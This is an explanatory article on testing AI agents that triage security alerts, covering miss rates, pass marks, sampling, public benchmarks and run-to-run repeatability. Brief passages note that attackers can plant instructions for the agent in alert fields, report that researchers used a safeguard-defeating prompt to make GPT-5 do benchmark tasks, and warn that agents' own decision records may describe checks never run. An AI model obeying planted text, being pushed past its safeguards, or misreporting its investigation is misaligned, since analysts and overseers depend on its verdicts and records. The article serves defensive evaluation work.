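# Evaluating AI agents for security operations: repeatability, decision records and failure handling

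## What security operations agents do and how they fail

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work begins with an alert, a notice from a detection tool that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and the SOC has to work out which ones. SOCs now give part of that job to AI agents. In these programs, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses what data to look up, reads it and reaches a verdict. The verdict is either to close the alert as harmless or to escalate it (pass it to a human analyst). Some agents can also act on accounts or machines, such as by signing a user out.

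Before a team relies on a security operations agent, it needs evidence that repeated runs on the same case agree, that the stored records let someone reconstruct each decision months later, and that the agent behaves safely when a data source breaks or a case is unlike any its owners prepared it for. How to test for these depends on what the job involves and where the agent goes wrong.

### How an alert moves through a SOC

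*The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) describes the core work of every SOC as collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats.

Software does most of the collecting and detecting. The central log store is a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) describes how a SIEM gathers log records from across a network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and raises alerts on unusual activity. Endpoint tools do similar work on individual laptops and servers. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the practitioners surveyed said endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

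Triage comes next. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the stage that handles most of the alert volume, where a first-tier analyst looks briefly at each alert and either closes it or escalates it to more senior colleagues. Those colleagues investigate what happened, on which machines and through which accounts. If the attack is real, they respond by cutting an infected machine off from the network, blocking traffic or revoking the credentials the attacker holds. A ticket system tracks the case from triage through response.

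### Connectors and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent uses software links called connectors to get information about an alert and to act on other systems. Each request it sends through a connector, including the arguments, is a tool call. An agent that handles sign-in alerts typically needs connectors to four systems: the SIEM, the endpoint tool, the ticket system and the identity service, which checks passwords and second factors and tracks who has an open session.

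Microsoft's documentation for its Security Alert Triage Agent describes one such arrangement. The agent began with phishing emails, and a preview version now covers some cloud alerts and three identity alerts, including password spraying (trying a few common passwords against many accounts). It starts when a relevant alert appears. If it judges the alert a false alarm, it labels it as one and resolves it. If it judges the activity malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. It explains its decision in writing in both cases. For identity alerts, the listed permissions let the agent read security data and manage alerts but not change accounts, so it can close a case by mistake but cannot lock anyone out. According to Microsoft's training material, the phishing version also opens suspicious files and links in a safe environment and examines screenshots.

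### One sign-in alert, step by step

In an invented example, a detection rule flags an accounts clerk's user account at 09:52. The account signed in from Leeds at 08:40 and from Warsaw at 09:40, the second time on a device new to the organisation. The clerk may have switched on a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from another country, or someone in Warsaw may have the clerk's password.

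The agent first reads the alert as text containing an account name, two sign-in times, two network addresses and a description of the device. If one system logs in local time and another in universal time, the agent may read the one-hour gap between the sign-ins as zero or two hours. The Australian guidance lists time zones among the common problems in combining logs, along with field names that differ between sources ("src_ip" in one, "sourceAddress" in another). An attacker may also control some of the text, such as the device name, and can try to insert instructions to the agent there.

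Next, the agent chooses a query. It could check whether the account has used the Warsaw address before, whether the clerk normally uses a VPN, or whether there was unusual activity in the mailbox after 09:40. A bad query is seldom obvious at this point, because the SIEM will return normal-looking results even if the query covers only the hour before the alert or searches the wrong log.

Suppose the agent asks for mailbox activity after 09:40 and gets back no rows. Perhaps nothing happened, the query was too narrow, or the SIEM never received the relevant logs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers and so cannot see what happens on the other two. Logs can also arrive late. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos suggested that, for critical systems, near-real-time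 collection may be preferable to a 15-minute wait. With that wait, the mailbox records from 09:40 would still be missing when the rule fired at 09:52. Agents handle empty results badly. Tsegai and colleagues found that they often took "no records" as support for closing an alert. A quiet failure, in which a connector returns old or partial data without an error, can mislead agents in the same way.

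Language models are good at producing plausible explanations, such as the VPN one, so when the agent reaches its verdict, it may close the alert based on an explanation that no log supports. It may also reach a different verdict on a second run, because most such models choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early on can lead to a different query later.

An agent's decision record is the stored account of what it saw, decided and relied on. The model that made the decisions usually writes the record too, and it can describe a check that the agent never ran or leave out a query that returned nothing. These errors matter because an analyst who opens the case three months later will have little else to rely on.

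Last, the agent acts. It closes the ticket, escalates it, or asks the identity service to revoke the clerk's sessions, which forces a fresh sign-in everywhere. The revocation request can name the wrong account, or it can time out and leave the agent unsure whether it worked. It can also succeed when the clerk really was using a VPN, interrupting legitimate work on the month-end accounts. Every step also depends on the agent's own access. Microsoft warns that if its agent runs under an ordinary user account and that account's authentication expires, the agent stops until someone renews it.

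Errors made early in an investigation affect later steps. An agent that misreads a time zone queries the wrong hour, finds nothing and closes the alert, leaving a record that looks sound. A test that checks only the verdict would catch the mistake if the activity was malicious, but would not show where it began. If the activity was harmless, the test would miss the mistake because closing the alert was the correct verdict.

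### How an agent differs from a playbook

SOCs automated some of this work before language models arrived. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform runs playbooks, which are scripts that engineers write in advance for particular events. A playbook for the Leeds and Warsaw alert might look up the second address in a list of company VPN addresses and close the alert if it finds a match. If it found no match and the device was new, it would revoke the sessions and open a ticket.

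The playbook takes that path every time. It will not detect that a second employee's account signed in from the same Warsaw address ten minutes earlier unless an engineer included that check. Tsegai and colleagues contrast agents with earlier automation, which follows a predefined procedure and does not decide what further information to gather when the evidence is insufficient. An agent can make that decision, which is the main argument for using one.

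Agents are harder to test than playbooks. An engineer can list a playbook's branches and test each one, and the same input will always take the same branch. An agent has no fixed list of branches to test, and it may respond differently to the same input. Playbooks can still fail, and the Australian guidance warns that a badly configured SOAR may treat normal behaviour as an incident and disrupt services. But a playbook repeats its mistake whenever it gets the same input, so a single test with that input exposes it. Teams can combine the two by letting the agent investigate and then choose from a short list of scripted actions. This limits the damage the final action can do, but it doesn't make the agent's verdict more predictable.

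### The example agent and its four outcomes

Suppose an agent handles 2,000 sign-in alerts a week, of which 20 (1%) are attacks and 1,980 are harmless. In its guidance on identity alerts, Microsoft separates harmless alerts into false alarms and "benign true positives", where the tool correctly detected something real but not malicious, such as a penetration test (an attack that the organisation itself commissioned).

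Each alert can end in one of four ways. In the table's hypothetical example, the agent closes 10% of the attacks and escalates 10% of the harmless alerts.

| | Agent escalates | Agent closes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (20 a week) | 18: an analyst investigates | 2: the attack may go on unseen |
| Harmless alert (1,980 a week) | 198: an analyst spends time on nothing | 1,782: the SOC saves that time |

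The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of real attacks that the agent closes as harmless. The agent in the table missed 2 of 20, or 10%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. The agent gets 1,800 of 2,000 verdicts right, or 90%, but an agent that closed every alert as harmless would score 99% and miss every attack.

Wrongly closing an alert is usually the most harmful error because nobody may look at the alert again. If the agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst loses some working time correcting the error, but if it closes an alert about a real attack, the intruder keeps access to the account. At a 10% miss rate, that happens about 104 times a year. Some of those attacks will set off other alerts later, but by then the attacker will have had more time.

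Wrong escalations also take up analysts' time. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey for the vendor Prophet Security, reports a median investigation time of about 45 minutes. At that rate the 198 needless escalations would take almost 150 hours a week, the working time of roughly four analysts, and only one escalated alert in twelve would be an attack. People who read mostly false alarms begin to miss real ones, so they may overlook attacks that the agent correctly escalated. The pass marks a team sets before testing determine how much of each error it accepts.

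Measured miss rates can be far above 10%. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs on alerts from a simulated four-day attack. Each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, though a sixth design of their own did much better. At a 40% miss rate, the agent in the example would close eight attacks every week. The test result does not apply directly to the example, however, because nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from scans of a website and none came from stolen sign-ins. Human triage is also an imperfect standard for comparison. Kohgadai's respondents leave an average of 28% of their alerts uninvestigated, and 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter.

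The harm an error does also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the example agent can only recommend, an analyst confirms every closure, and a wrong verdict does harm when the analyst accepts it. If it can close alerts, the two attacks it misses each week are archived without review. If it can also revoke sessions, and does so whenever it escalates, each week it will cut off 18 attackers and sign out up to 198 legitimate users.

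### How widely SOCs use agents

AI adoption figures for late 2026 vary widely, mostly because they count different things. In Crowley's sponsored survey of 444 respondents, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% informally, often with no agreed way of checking the output. Among the 250 people in the Prophet Security survey, 40% ran AI in their SOC and 56% were evaluating or piloting it. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a similar figure, 39% in full production, from a survey by Dropzone AI, another vendor.

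Agents in the strict sense appear to be much rarer. Dropzone AI's summary of a 2026 report by the analyst firm Gartner puts the market penetration of AI SOC agents at 1% to 5%, compared with 20% to 50% for AI assistants inside existing security products. A team whose analysts paste alerts into a chatbot can truthfully report in a survey that it uses AI, which probably explains much of the gap. The Hacker News (2026) cites an industry report that the use of AI agents in SOCs rose 118% in a year, but without a starting level, that growth rate gives little indication of how common they are.

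Few teams let the software work alone. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% required a human to review every verdict before closure. 44% let AI recommend steps for a person to carry out, 30% let it take low-risk actions automatically, 13% also allowed medium-risk actions, 13% kept it to read-only triage, and none granted full autonomy. Sophos, which runs security monitoring for more than 60,000 customers, says that autonomous functions close more than half of its cases. This self-reported figure covers several systems working in layers rather than a single agent.

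Gartner analysts Craig Lawson and Andrew Davies forecast that 70% of large SOCs will pilot AI agents by 2028, but that only 15% "will achieve measurable improvements without structured evaluation". Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026) omits "without structured evaluation" from its headline, although the 15% forecast concerns only teams that skip proper testing. The article gives no method for the forecast. Some current evaluation practices could lead to the problem it describes. In the Prophet Security survey, 32% of respondents checked verdicts against labelled data or simulated attacks, 19% relied on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% had no formal process.

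## Choosing test cases and setting pass marks

A team that wants to test an agent on past alerts should first list the actions the agent may take, write down the worst error each action allows, and set a pass mark for each. It should collect test cases only after that, because the pass marks determine how many cases the test needs. The team should also set the marks before any run, because people who have already seen a score of 94% tend to find reasons to accept it.

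*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the non-profit MLCommons, proposes a similar discipline for banks. Before the runs, a bank states what an agent may and may not do and sets minimum results, called floors. An agent that fails a safety floor fails the assessment, however good its average. The draft grades actions mainly by how hard they are to undo. Recommending a verdict is fully reversible, closing a case is "semi-reversible", and changing access permissions is irreversible. In a SOC, closing an alert may be harder to undo than "semi-reversible" suggests, because anyone can reopen the alert but nobody has a reason to.

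One of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples is an agent that triages financial-crime alerts. It may read case data and recommend a verdict, but it may not close a case or freeze an account. One floor is that it never invents a fact in its written report. The draft sets no number for most floors, and Hsu and colleagues have not yet tried the scheme on real deployments, so a SOC has to choose its own figures.

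### Pass marks for the example agent

The marks below suit the example agent. Another SOC could reasonably choose different ones.

| Power | Worst error | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a verdict for an analyst to confirm | The analyst accepts a recommendation to close a real attack | Miss rate of at most 10% |
| Close alerts unreviewed | A real attack goes into the archive and nobody looks at it again | Miss rate of at most 3% |
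| Escalate alerts | Needless escalations fill the queue and analysts stop reading carefully | At most 10% of harmless alerts escalated |
| Revoke sessions | Staff lose access for no reason, or the agent signs out the wrong person | Sessions revoked on at most 1% of harmless alerts, and never for an account outside the alert |

An agent that closes alerts without review needs a stricter pass mark than one that makes recommendations to an analyst, because nobody checks its decisions. If a recommending agent misses 10% of attacks and analysts catch 70% of those errors, the combined miss rate is 3%. An agent working without analysts would have to miss no more than 3% of attacks to match that.

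This arithmetic assumes that analysts actually check each recommendation. An agent that misses 10% of attacks and escalates 10% of harmless alerts recommends closing 1,784 alerts a week. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 60 hours, nearly all of it spent confirming correct answers. People doing such work start to approve without looking. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how its reviewers behave, regardless of what its settings require. They suggest measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch wrong proposals that testers plant in the queue. If analysts approve everything, the team should hold a recommending agent to the 3% mark.

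The pass mark for revoking sessions allows about 20 wrongful sign-outs a week, but the agent could cause 198 if it revoked sessions whenever it escalated. To pass, it would have to require stronger evidence for revoking than for escalating, or leave revocation to analysts.

The team should also decide in advance how to score a run that ends without a verdict, which can happen when a model runs out of time or refuses a case because the material resembles an attack. Such a run can count as an escalation only if the alert then reaches an analyst's queue. If the alert concerned an attack and would sit unread, the run is a miss.

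### How many attacks the test needs

When harmless alerts far outnumber attacks, the share of an agent's closures that are correct stays high almost regardless of how many attacks it misses. Suppose that in one week the example agent closes all 1,980 harmless alerts and 8 of the 20 attacks. Of its 1,988 closures, 1,980 (99.6%) are correct, but it has missed 40% of the attacks.

Spot checks have the same weakness. If a manager reviews 100 of those 1,988 closures at random, the sample has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of the 8 missed attacks. The team has to measure the miss rate on cases it already knows to be attacks, and it needs to work out how many of these to use.

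Suppose the agent's true miss rate is p, and the team tests it on n independent attack cases. The chance that it catches one attack is 1 − p, so the chance that it catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect score is therefore possible even for an agent that sometimes misses. To find the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

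(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent misses none of 100 independent attack cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%). If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would have no misses. A perfect score on a single week's 20 attacks gives a bound of about 14%, which is too high even for an agent that only recommends actions.

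The example's pass mark for closing alerts unreviewed is therefore a 95% upper bound of 3% on the miss rate, which the agent can meet by catching all 100 attacks in the test. This is still a tolerant standard, because the SOC faces 1,040 attack alerts a year and a 3% miss rate would mean about 31 missed attacks. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 attack cases without a miss.

A test that permits no misses also fails many good agents. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% has a 37% chance of catching all 100 attacks. With a larger set, the team can permit a few misses and keep the same 3% bound: one miss in about 160 cases, or two in about 210. The 1% agent passes the 210-case version about 65% of the time. The team has to fix the number of cases and permitted misses beforehand. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

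The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and alerts often are not. One intruder trying the same password against 60 accounts can set off 60 nearly identical alerts, and an agent that recognises one will probably recognise all of them. If 100 attack alerts come from ten such campaigns, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases, and a perfect score on ten cases leaves a bound of about 26%. Running one case a hundred times doesn't help either, because it measures how consistently the agent handles that case.

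### Sampling past alerts

A random sample of past alerts would need about 10,000 alerts to yield 100 attacks. The team should instead draw the two kinds separately, say 100 attacks and 300 harmless alerts. If none of the 300 harmless alerts leads to a wrongful sign-out, the same rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the wrongful sign-out rate. Those 300 alerts are also enough to test the escalation mark, which the agent meets if it escalates no more than 20 of them.

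The miss rate and the rate of needless escalation measured on such a set also apply to live work, but figures that combine attacks and harmless cases do not. Suppose the agent catches all 100 attacks and escalates 30 of the 300 harmless cases. In the test, 77% of its escalations are attacks. In a normal week, the same agent would escalate 20 attacks and 198 harmless alerts, so only 9% of its escalations would be attacks.

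Within each group, the team should sample by alert type and by time. Sign-ins from two distant places, password spraying and repeated second-factor prompts require different queries, and an agent can be good at investigating one and poor at another. A simple random sample may contain almost no alerts of the rarer types. If the team adds extra cases of a rare type, it has to weight the results back to that type's normal share when estimating the weekly number of errors. If it has only a handful of attacks of some type, it is sensible to let the agent make recommendations on those alerts but not close them. Types that the team never uses when configuring the agent are for a separate test of how it handles unfamiliar cases.

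Sampling cases from a full year covers holidays, month-end work and changes to the network. If the company replaced its VPN in June, cases from May contain addresses that no longer exist, though they still show how the agent handles a different set of addresses. The test must exclude cases that engineers used to adjust the agent's instructions, most simply by configuring the agent on older cases and testing it on newer ones. Many SIEMs delete logs after some months, so the team also needs to save the logs surrounding each case before then.

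Past incidents alone may not supply 100 independent attacks. The team can add attacks from penetration tests, or insert recordings of real attacks into ordinary logs, changing the times and account names to match. The added attacks should vary, because if they all happen on a weekday afternoon against a newly created account, the agent can score well by recognizing that pattern. Past incidents are also biased, because they include only attacks that somebody caught. A test built from them contains few attacks of the kind that earlier tools and analysts overlooked, so the true miss rate is probably higher than the measured one.

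### Wrong labels and leaked answers

A closed ticket records what someone decided, which may differ from what happened. If the pass mark allows an agent to miss at most 3% of attacks, a few wrong labels can decide the result. If 4 of the 100 attack cases were really staff logging in on holiday, a careful agent will close them, score four misses and fail. Errors in the other direction are harder to see. If an analyst closed a real attack as harmless, an agent that repeats the mistake gets credit, while one that escalates the alert gets marked down.

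Two analysts should label every attack case independently, without seeing the old verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. They need a written rule for awkward cases such as penetration tests. If the evidence cannot settle a case, the correct verdict is to escalate. Some label errors will appear only after the run, when someone reviews the agent's apparent mistakes. The team should also recheck a sample of the apparent successes, because if it rechecks only the apparent mistakes, every correction raises the agent's score.

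Labels copied from earlier automation are especially risky because there may be thousands of them and they look consistent. Suppose an old playbook closed every alert whose address was on the company's VPN list. If an attacker signed in through the VPN with a stolen password, the resulting alert would be labelled "harmless". A test on these labels measures how closely the agent imitates the playbook, including its mistakes. The ticket history usually shows whether a person or a script set each verdict, and analysts should review the scripted ones before anyone uses them.

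Researchers can avoid the problem by taking labels from the attack itself. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) did this for an alert-triage test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, matching each alert's addresses, ports and time to traffic records that already marked which connections were malicious. A SOC can do the same with its own staged attacks, because it knows what the testers did and when.

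Even with correct labels, the answer can leak to the agent. The accounts clerk's alert fired at 09:52, but the ticket may now contain a note from 11:30: "User not in Poland, password reset." An agent connected to the ticket system will read it and reach the right verdict without investigating. Other clues are less obvious, such as a priority someone raised at 10:15, the name of the incident-response specialist who took the case, or an identity service that shows the account as disabled. The test has to present every system as it stood when the alert fired, including the gaps where logs had not yet arrived.

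Question wording and file names can also reveal answers. Jajodia and colleagues built part of their test from public training exercises whose solutions are available online. They renamed files such as "steal.pcap" and removed company names that might prompt a model to recall a published solution. They also rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. For example, they changed "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" to a question about whether there was any evidence of port scanning.

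Running the agent with its connectors switched off is a simple check for leaked answers. If it scores nearly as well without them, the test has not shown that it can investigate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents' cost and performance, includes this check for Boss of the SOC v1, a public investigation exercise from Splunk. Some models could answer a substantial share of the questions without any logs, presumably because the exercise is old and widely discussed. Private tickets are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but the same check would expose clues in the alert text.

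### What public benchmarks measure

Building a test set takes weeks. Several existing public benchmarks measure related skills under controlled conditions, but a SOC cannot use any of them to find the miss rate it needs for its own alerts.

The test closest to triage is SIABench, which Jajodia and colleagues built at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. One part contains 25 incidents with 229 questions about memory images, malicious files, network traffic and logs. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. An early error often led to later ones, because a model that fails to extract a malicious file cannot analyse it.

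The other part of SIABench contains 135 network alerts, of which 55 are attacks and 80 are false alarms. GPT-5 was 97.1% accurate on one group of 35 alerts, but it missed one of the group's five attacks. One miss in five is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 66%. Over both groups, GPT-5 missed 3 of 55 attacks, which lowers the upper bound to about 13.5%, but that figure assumes that alerts cut from the same traffic recordings are independent. GPT-5 also refused some of the benchmark's tasks until the researchers used a prompt designed to defeat its safeguards, and a SOC could hardly rely on such a prompt in daily work.

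Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) test longer investigations in *ExCyTIn-Bench*. They staged eight attacks, each modelled on a real one, in the cloud systems of a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs. They then linked alerts to the accounts, addresses and files involved, and chose pairs of alerts. For each pair, a language model wrote a question that starts from one alert and whose answer is found at the other. The agent writes its own database queries to find the answer. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer that contains the last intermediate finding earns 0.4, and each earlier finding is worth 0.4 times the one after it.

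Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the paper's 2026 version, averaged 0.606 on the 589 test questions. It scored 0.825 on the incident most like the example agent's work, which involved password spraying and account takeover. But every question concerns an attack, so an agent never has to decide that an alert is harmless. Nine of the twelve authors work at Microsoft, which sells a triage agent and the log platform that the benchmark imitates.

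*CyberSOCEval* (Bali, Bejean and colleagues, 2025) has 609 multiple-choice questions on malware and 588 on threat-intelligence reports. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks all the right options and no others. Models scored about 23% to 34% on malware and 43% to 53% on the reports, while guessing would score less than 2% on either set. The model receives all the evidence with the question, so the test doesn't measure whether it would have looked for that evidence. The team came from Meta and CrowdStrike, a security vendor whose product generated the malware reports.

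At the opposite extreme, *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives an agent no question to answer. The agent searches a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and flags the time of each malicious event. The benchmark is built from recordings of 106 attack procedures, with times shifted and names disguised. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to flag at least half the malicious events for every tactic, which is a broad aim of an attacker, such as stealing credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models for none.

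Simbian, which published this benchmark, sells AI for security operations and so has an interest in the result. It released the benchmark with the message that models fail at defence without a "sophisticated harness", meaning the software built around them. The release gives the best model's score as an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic, which is far more flattering than the paper's figure of 3.8% of all events. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* identifies Kumar, one of the paper's three authors, as the company's chief executive. SecurityBrief US quotes a claim that Simbian's own approach reaches 95% accuracy in customers' systems, but the miss rate can't be worked out from that figure. None of this makes the benchmark's low scores wrong. However, the benchmark tests searching raw logs without a lead, which is much harder than triaging an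 alert that points to one account.

| Benchmark | Harmless alerts to close | Who finds the evidence | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIABench, by Jajodia and colleagues | Yes, 80 of 135 | The agent, in supplied files | Questions and alerts answered correctly |
| ExCyTIn-Bench, by Wu and colleagues | No | The agent, in 57 log tables | Correct answers, with partial credit |
| CyberSOCEval, by Bali and colleagues | No | The test supplies it | Exact multiple-choice answers |
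| Cyber Defense Benchmark, by Chona and colleagues | No | The agent, with no starting question | Malicious events flagged |

SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises four benchmarks, including ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSOCEval, for testing isolated tasks when security work is a continuous process. The benchmarks supply the right question and often the evidence, but much of an analyst's skill lies in deciding what to ask and when to stop. The article also objects that language models, sometimes from the company whose model is being tested, write the questions or grade the answers, and that many results come from single runs with no measure of variation.

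Most of SentinelLABS's criticism is fair, but its claim that all current benchmarks use language models to evaluate other models is too broad. SentinelLABS itself reports that CyberSOCEval used models to write questions but scores the answers by a fixed calculation. It also credits that benchmark's confidence intervals and ExCyTIn-Bench's realistic logs. SentinelLABS belongs to SentinelOne, a security vendor that competes with Microsoft and CrowdStrike. SIABench and the Cyber Defense Benchmark, which the article does not review, address some of its objections by including harmless alerts and withholding the question. ALERT-BENCH and SIR-Bench are relevant to judging whether a verdict rests on evidence.

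Benchmarks also tend to leave out cost. *Beyond Success Rate* compares agents at fixed budgets and finds that extra money helps attackers more than defenders. On a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% within $0.80 per challenge and 86.4% within $2.10. On Splunk's investigation exercise, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The strongest models were close to their best after about 20 tool calls. At $2.10 an alert, the example agent would cost $4,200 a week. A SOC should test its agent under the spending and time limits it will have in live use, and count any run that exceeds them as having no verdict.

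Public benchmarks are still useful for narrowing a choice of models before the expensive testing begins, and for a quick check when a supplier replaces the model inside an agent. Their scores date quickly, since newer models have replaced most of those tested here. A SOC can also directly copy features of their design, which stay useful for longer: ExCyTIn-Bench's frozen copy of the logs, SIABench's neutral wording, and the Cyber Defense Benchmark's rule that strength on one kind of attack can't make up for weakness on another.

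## Measuring whether repeated runs agree

Running each test case once shows whether the agent reached the right verdict that time, but the agent may reach a different verdict on the next run. If it escalates an alert on Monday and closes an identical one on Thursday, an engineer who reruns Thursday's case to find the fault may see the agent get it right. Miss rates don't reveal this inconsistency, because an agent that always misses the same few attacks can have the same miss rate as one that misses each of many attacks occasionally.

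Repeatability is the degree to which runs on the same case, under the same conditions, give the same verdicts and actions. A team measures it by running every test case several times and comparing the results. The comparison doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it also works on unlabelled alerts.

### Why identical cases get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and the software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If a token has score z and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose the agent is choosing its first query between two tokens, "VPN" with a score of 2 and "mailbox" with a score of 1. It picks "VPN" 73% of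 the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score.

Users cannot always choose the temperature. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that suppliers don't offer the setting for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

Even at temperature zero, a shared server can give different answers to the same request, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A busy server processes several requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of additions. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a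 rounding difference can decide which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on two small models. They sent each model three medical prompts, 20 times each at temperature zero, with and without a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draw), which made twelve combinations. When the server handled one request at a time, every combination gave 20 identical answers. When other requests shared the server, four of the twelve gave more than one answer, and fixing the seed did not prevent this. The varying answers to one prompt all named the same treatment in different words, but in an investigation even a change of wording can lead to a different query later.

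A supplier may also change the model behind a product name, or the instructions it gives that model, without telling customers. Dated model names reduce this risk. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) used claude-3-haiku-20240307, whose name identifies a single version, and GPT-5-mini, whose name could later refer to a newer version.

The evidence can change too. If mailbox logs arrive 15 minutes late, a run at 09:53 finds nothing suspicious and a run at 10:10 may find a new forwarding rule. Between runs, the SIEM may delete old records, a colleague may add a note to the ticket, or a threat-intelligence service may add the Warsaw address to its list of known attackers. The agent can also alter the evidence. If its first run revokes the clerk's sessions, its second run will start with those sessions already revoked. Mehta (2026) points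 out in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* that runs stop being independent when an earlier one changes a database that later ones read.

### Running the test

To measure the agent's own variation, the team has to hold everything else still:

1. Freeze the data. Copy the logs, tickets and identity records as they stood when each alert fired, and point every connector at the copy.
2. Fix the versions of the model, the agent's instructions and its tools, and store them with the results.
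3. Reset the state before every run, including tickets, sessions and anything the agent remembers from earlier cases.
4. Run each case K times under the settings the agent will have in live use, including its temperature, its time limit and a normally busy server.
5. Repeat the runs on live systems with the agent's power to change anything switched off.

The clock also needs to be fixed at the same time for every run on the frozen copy. Otherwise, a search for "the last 24 hours" covers a different period each time, and this change in the test makes the agent appear inconsistent.

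Five runs per case is a practical starting point. For the set of 100 attacks and 300 harmless alerts, that means 2,000 runs, as many as the example agent would do in a normal week. Five runs will still miss some variation. An attack that the agent escalates 80% of the time has a 33% chance of being escalated in all five runs, and an 11% chance of being escalated in all ten if the test is extended to ten runs. One run per case is unreliable even for choosing between models. Mehta compared four models and found that single-run tests ranked them wrongly 29% of the time.

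Comparing the frozen runs with the live ones helps to separate the causes of disagreement. Suppose that, on the same recent alerts, pairs of runs reach different verdicts 9% of the time with frozen data and 14% of the time on live systems. The agent and the model service account for the 9%, and changing data probably accounts for most of the other five points. A team that hosts its own model can also remove nearly all the model's randomness by setting the temperature to zero and sending one request at a time. If results on the frozen set shift from one month to the next without any change by the team, the supplier has probably changed something, and the agent needs retesting.

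Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero to make results vary less between runs. This helps them find the causes of variation, but it is a misleading measure of the live agent's repeatability. Rabanser and colleagues list this setting as a limitation of their study, because agents that need a higher temperature to perform well may be less repeatable than the study's results suggest.

### What counts as agreement

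Two runs can agree in one respect and differ in another, so the team should compare them at four levels.

| Level | Two runs agree if | Example of disagreement on the clerk's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Both close the alert or both escalate it | One run closes it and the other escalates it |
| Action and target | Both request the same changes to the same accounts, machines or tickets | Both escalate, but one revokes the clerk's sessions and the other revokes the clerk's manager's |
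| Evidence retrieved | Their queries return the same relevant records | Only one run finds failed sign-ins to other accounts from the Warsaw address |
| Tool sequence | They call the same tools in the same order | One checks the VPN list before the mailbox and the other checks it afterwards |

When repeated runs reach different verdicts or take different actions, the disagreement matters in itself. Differences in evidence matter when they could change the verdict. Calling tools in a different order may not matter at all, although it helps engineers find where two runs diverged.

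The team needs a written rule for when two actions count as the same. Two revocation requests that differ only in their timestamps are the same action, but requests sent to different addresses may not be. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same medical referral to two addresses on a patient-record server, which created the referral at one and rejected it at the other. The rule must also count a missing action as a difference. If one run revokes the clerk's sessions and another does nothing, comparing only the runs that acted would hide the disagreement.

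To compare the evidence two runs used, the team can list the records each run retrieved and divide the number in both lists by the number in at least one. This figure is hard to interpret for large result sets, since two runs may share thousands of routine entries and differ in the only one that matters. An analyst can instead mark the decisive records in each case and count how many runs retrieved them, which is often more useful.

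### Four measures on 100 attack cases

Suppose the team runs each of its 100 attack cases five times. The agent escalates 80 cases in all five runs, 15 in four runs and 5 in two.

| Cases | Runs that escalated | Success rate p | Pairwise disagreement | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Average of all 100 | | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.856 |

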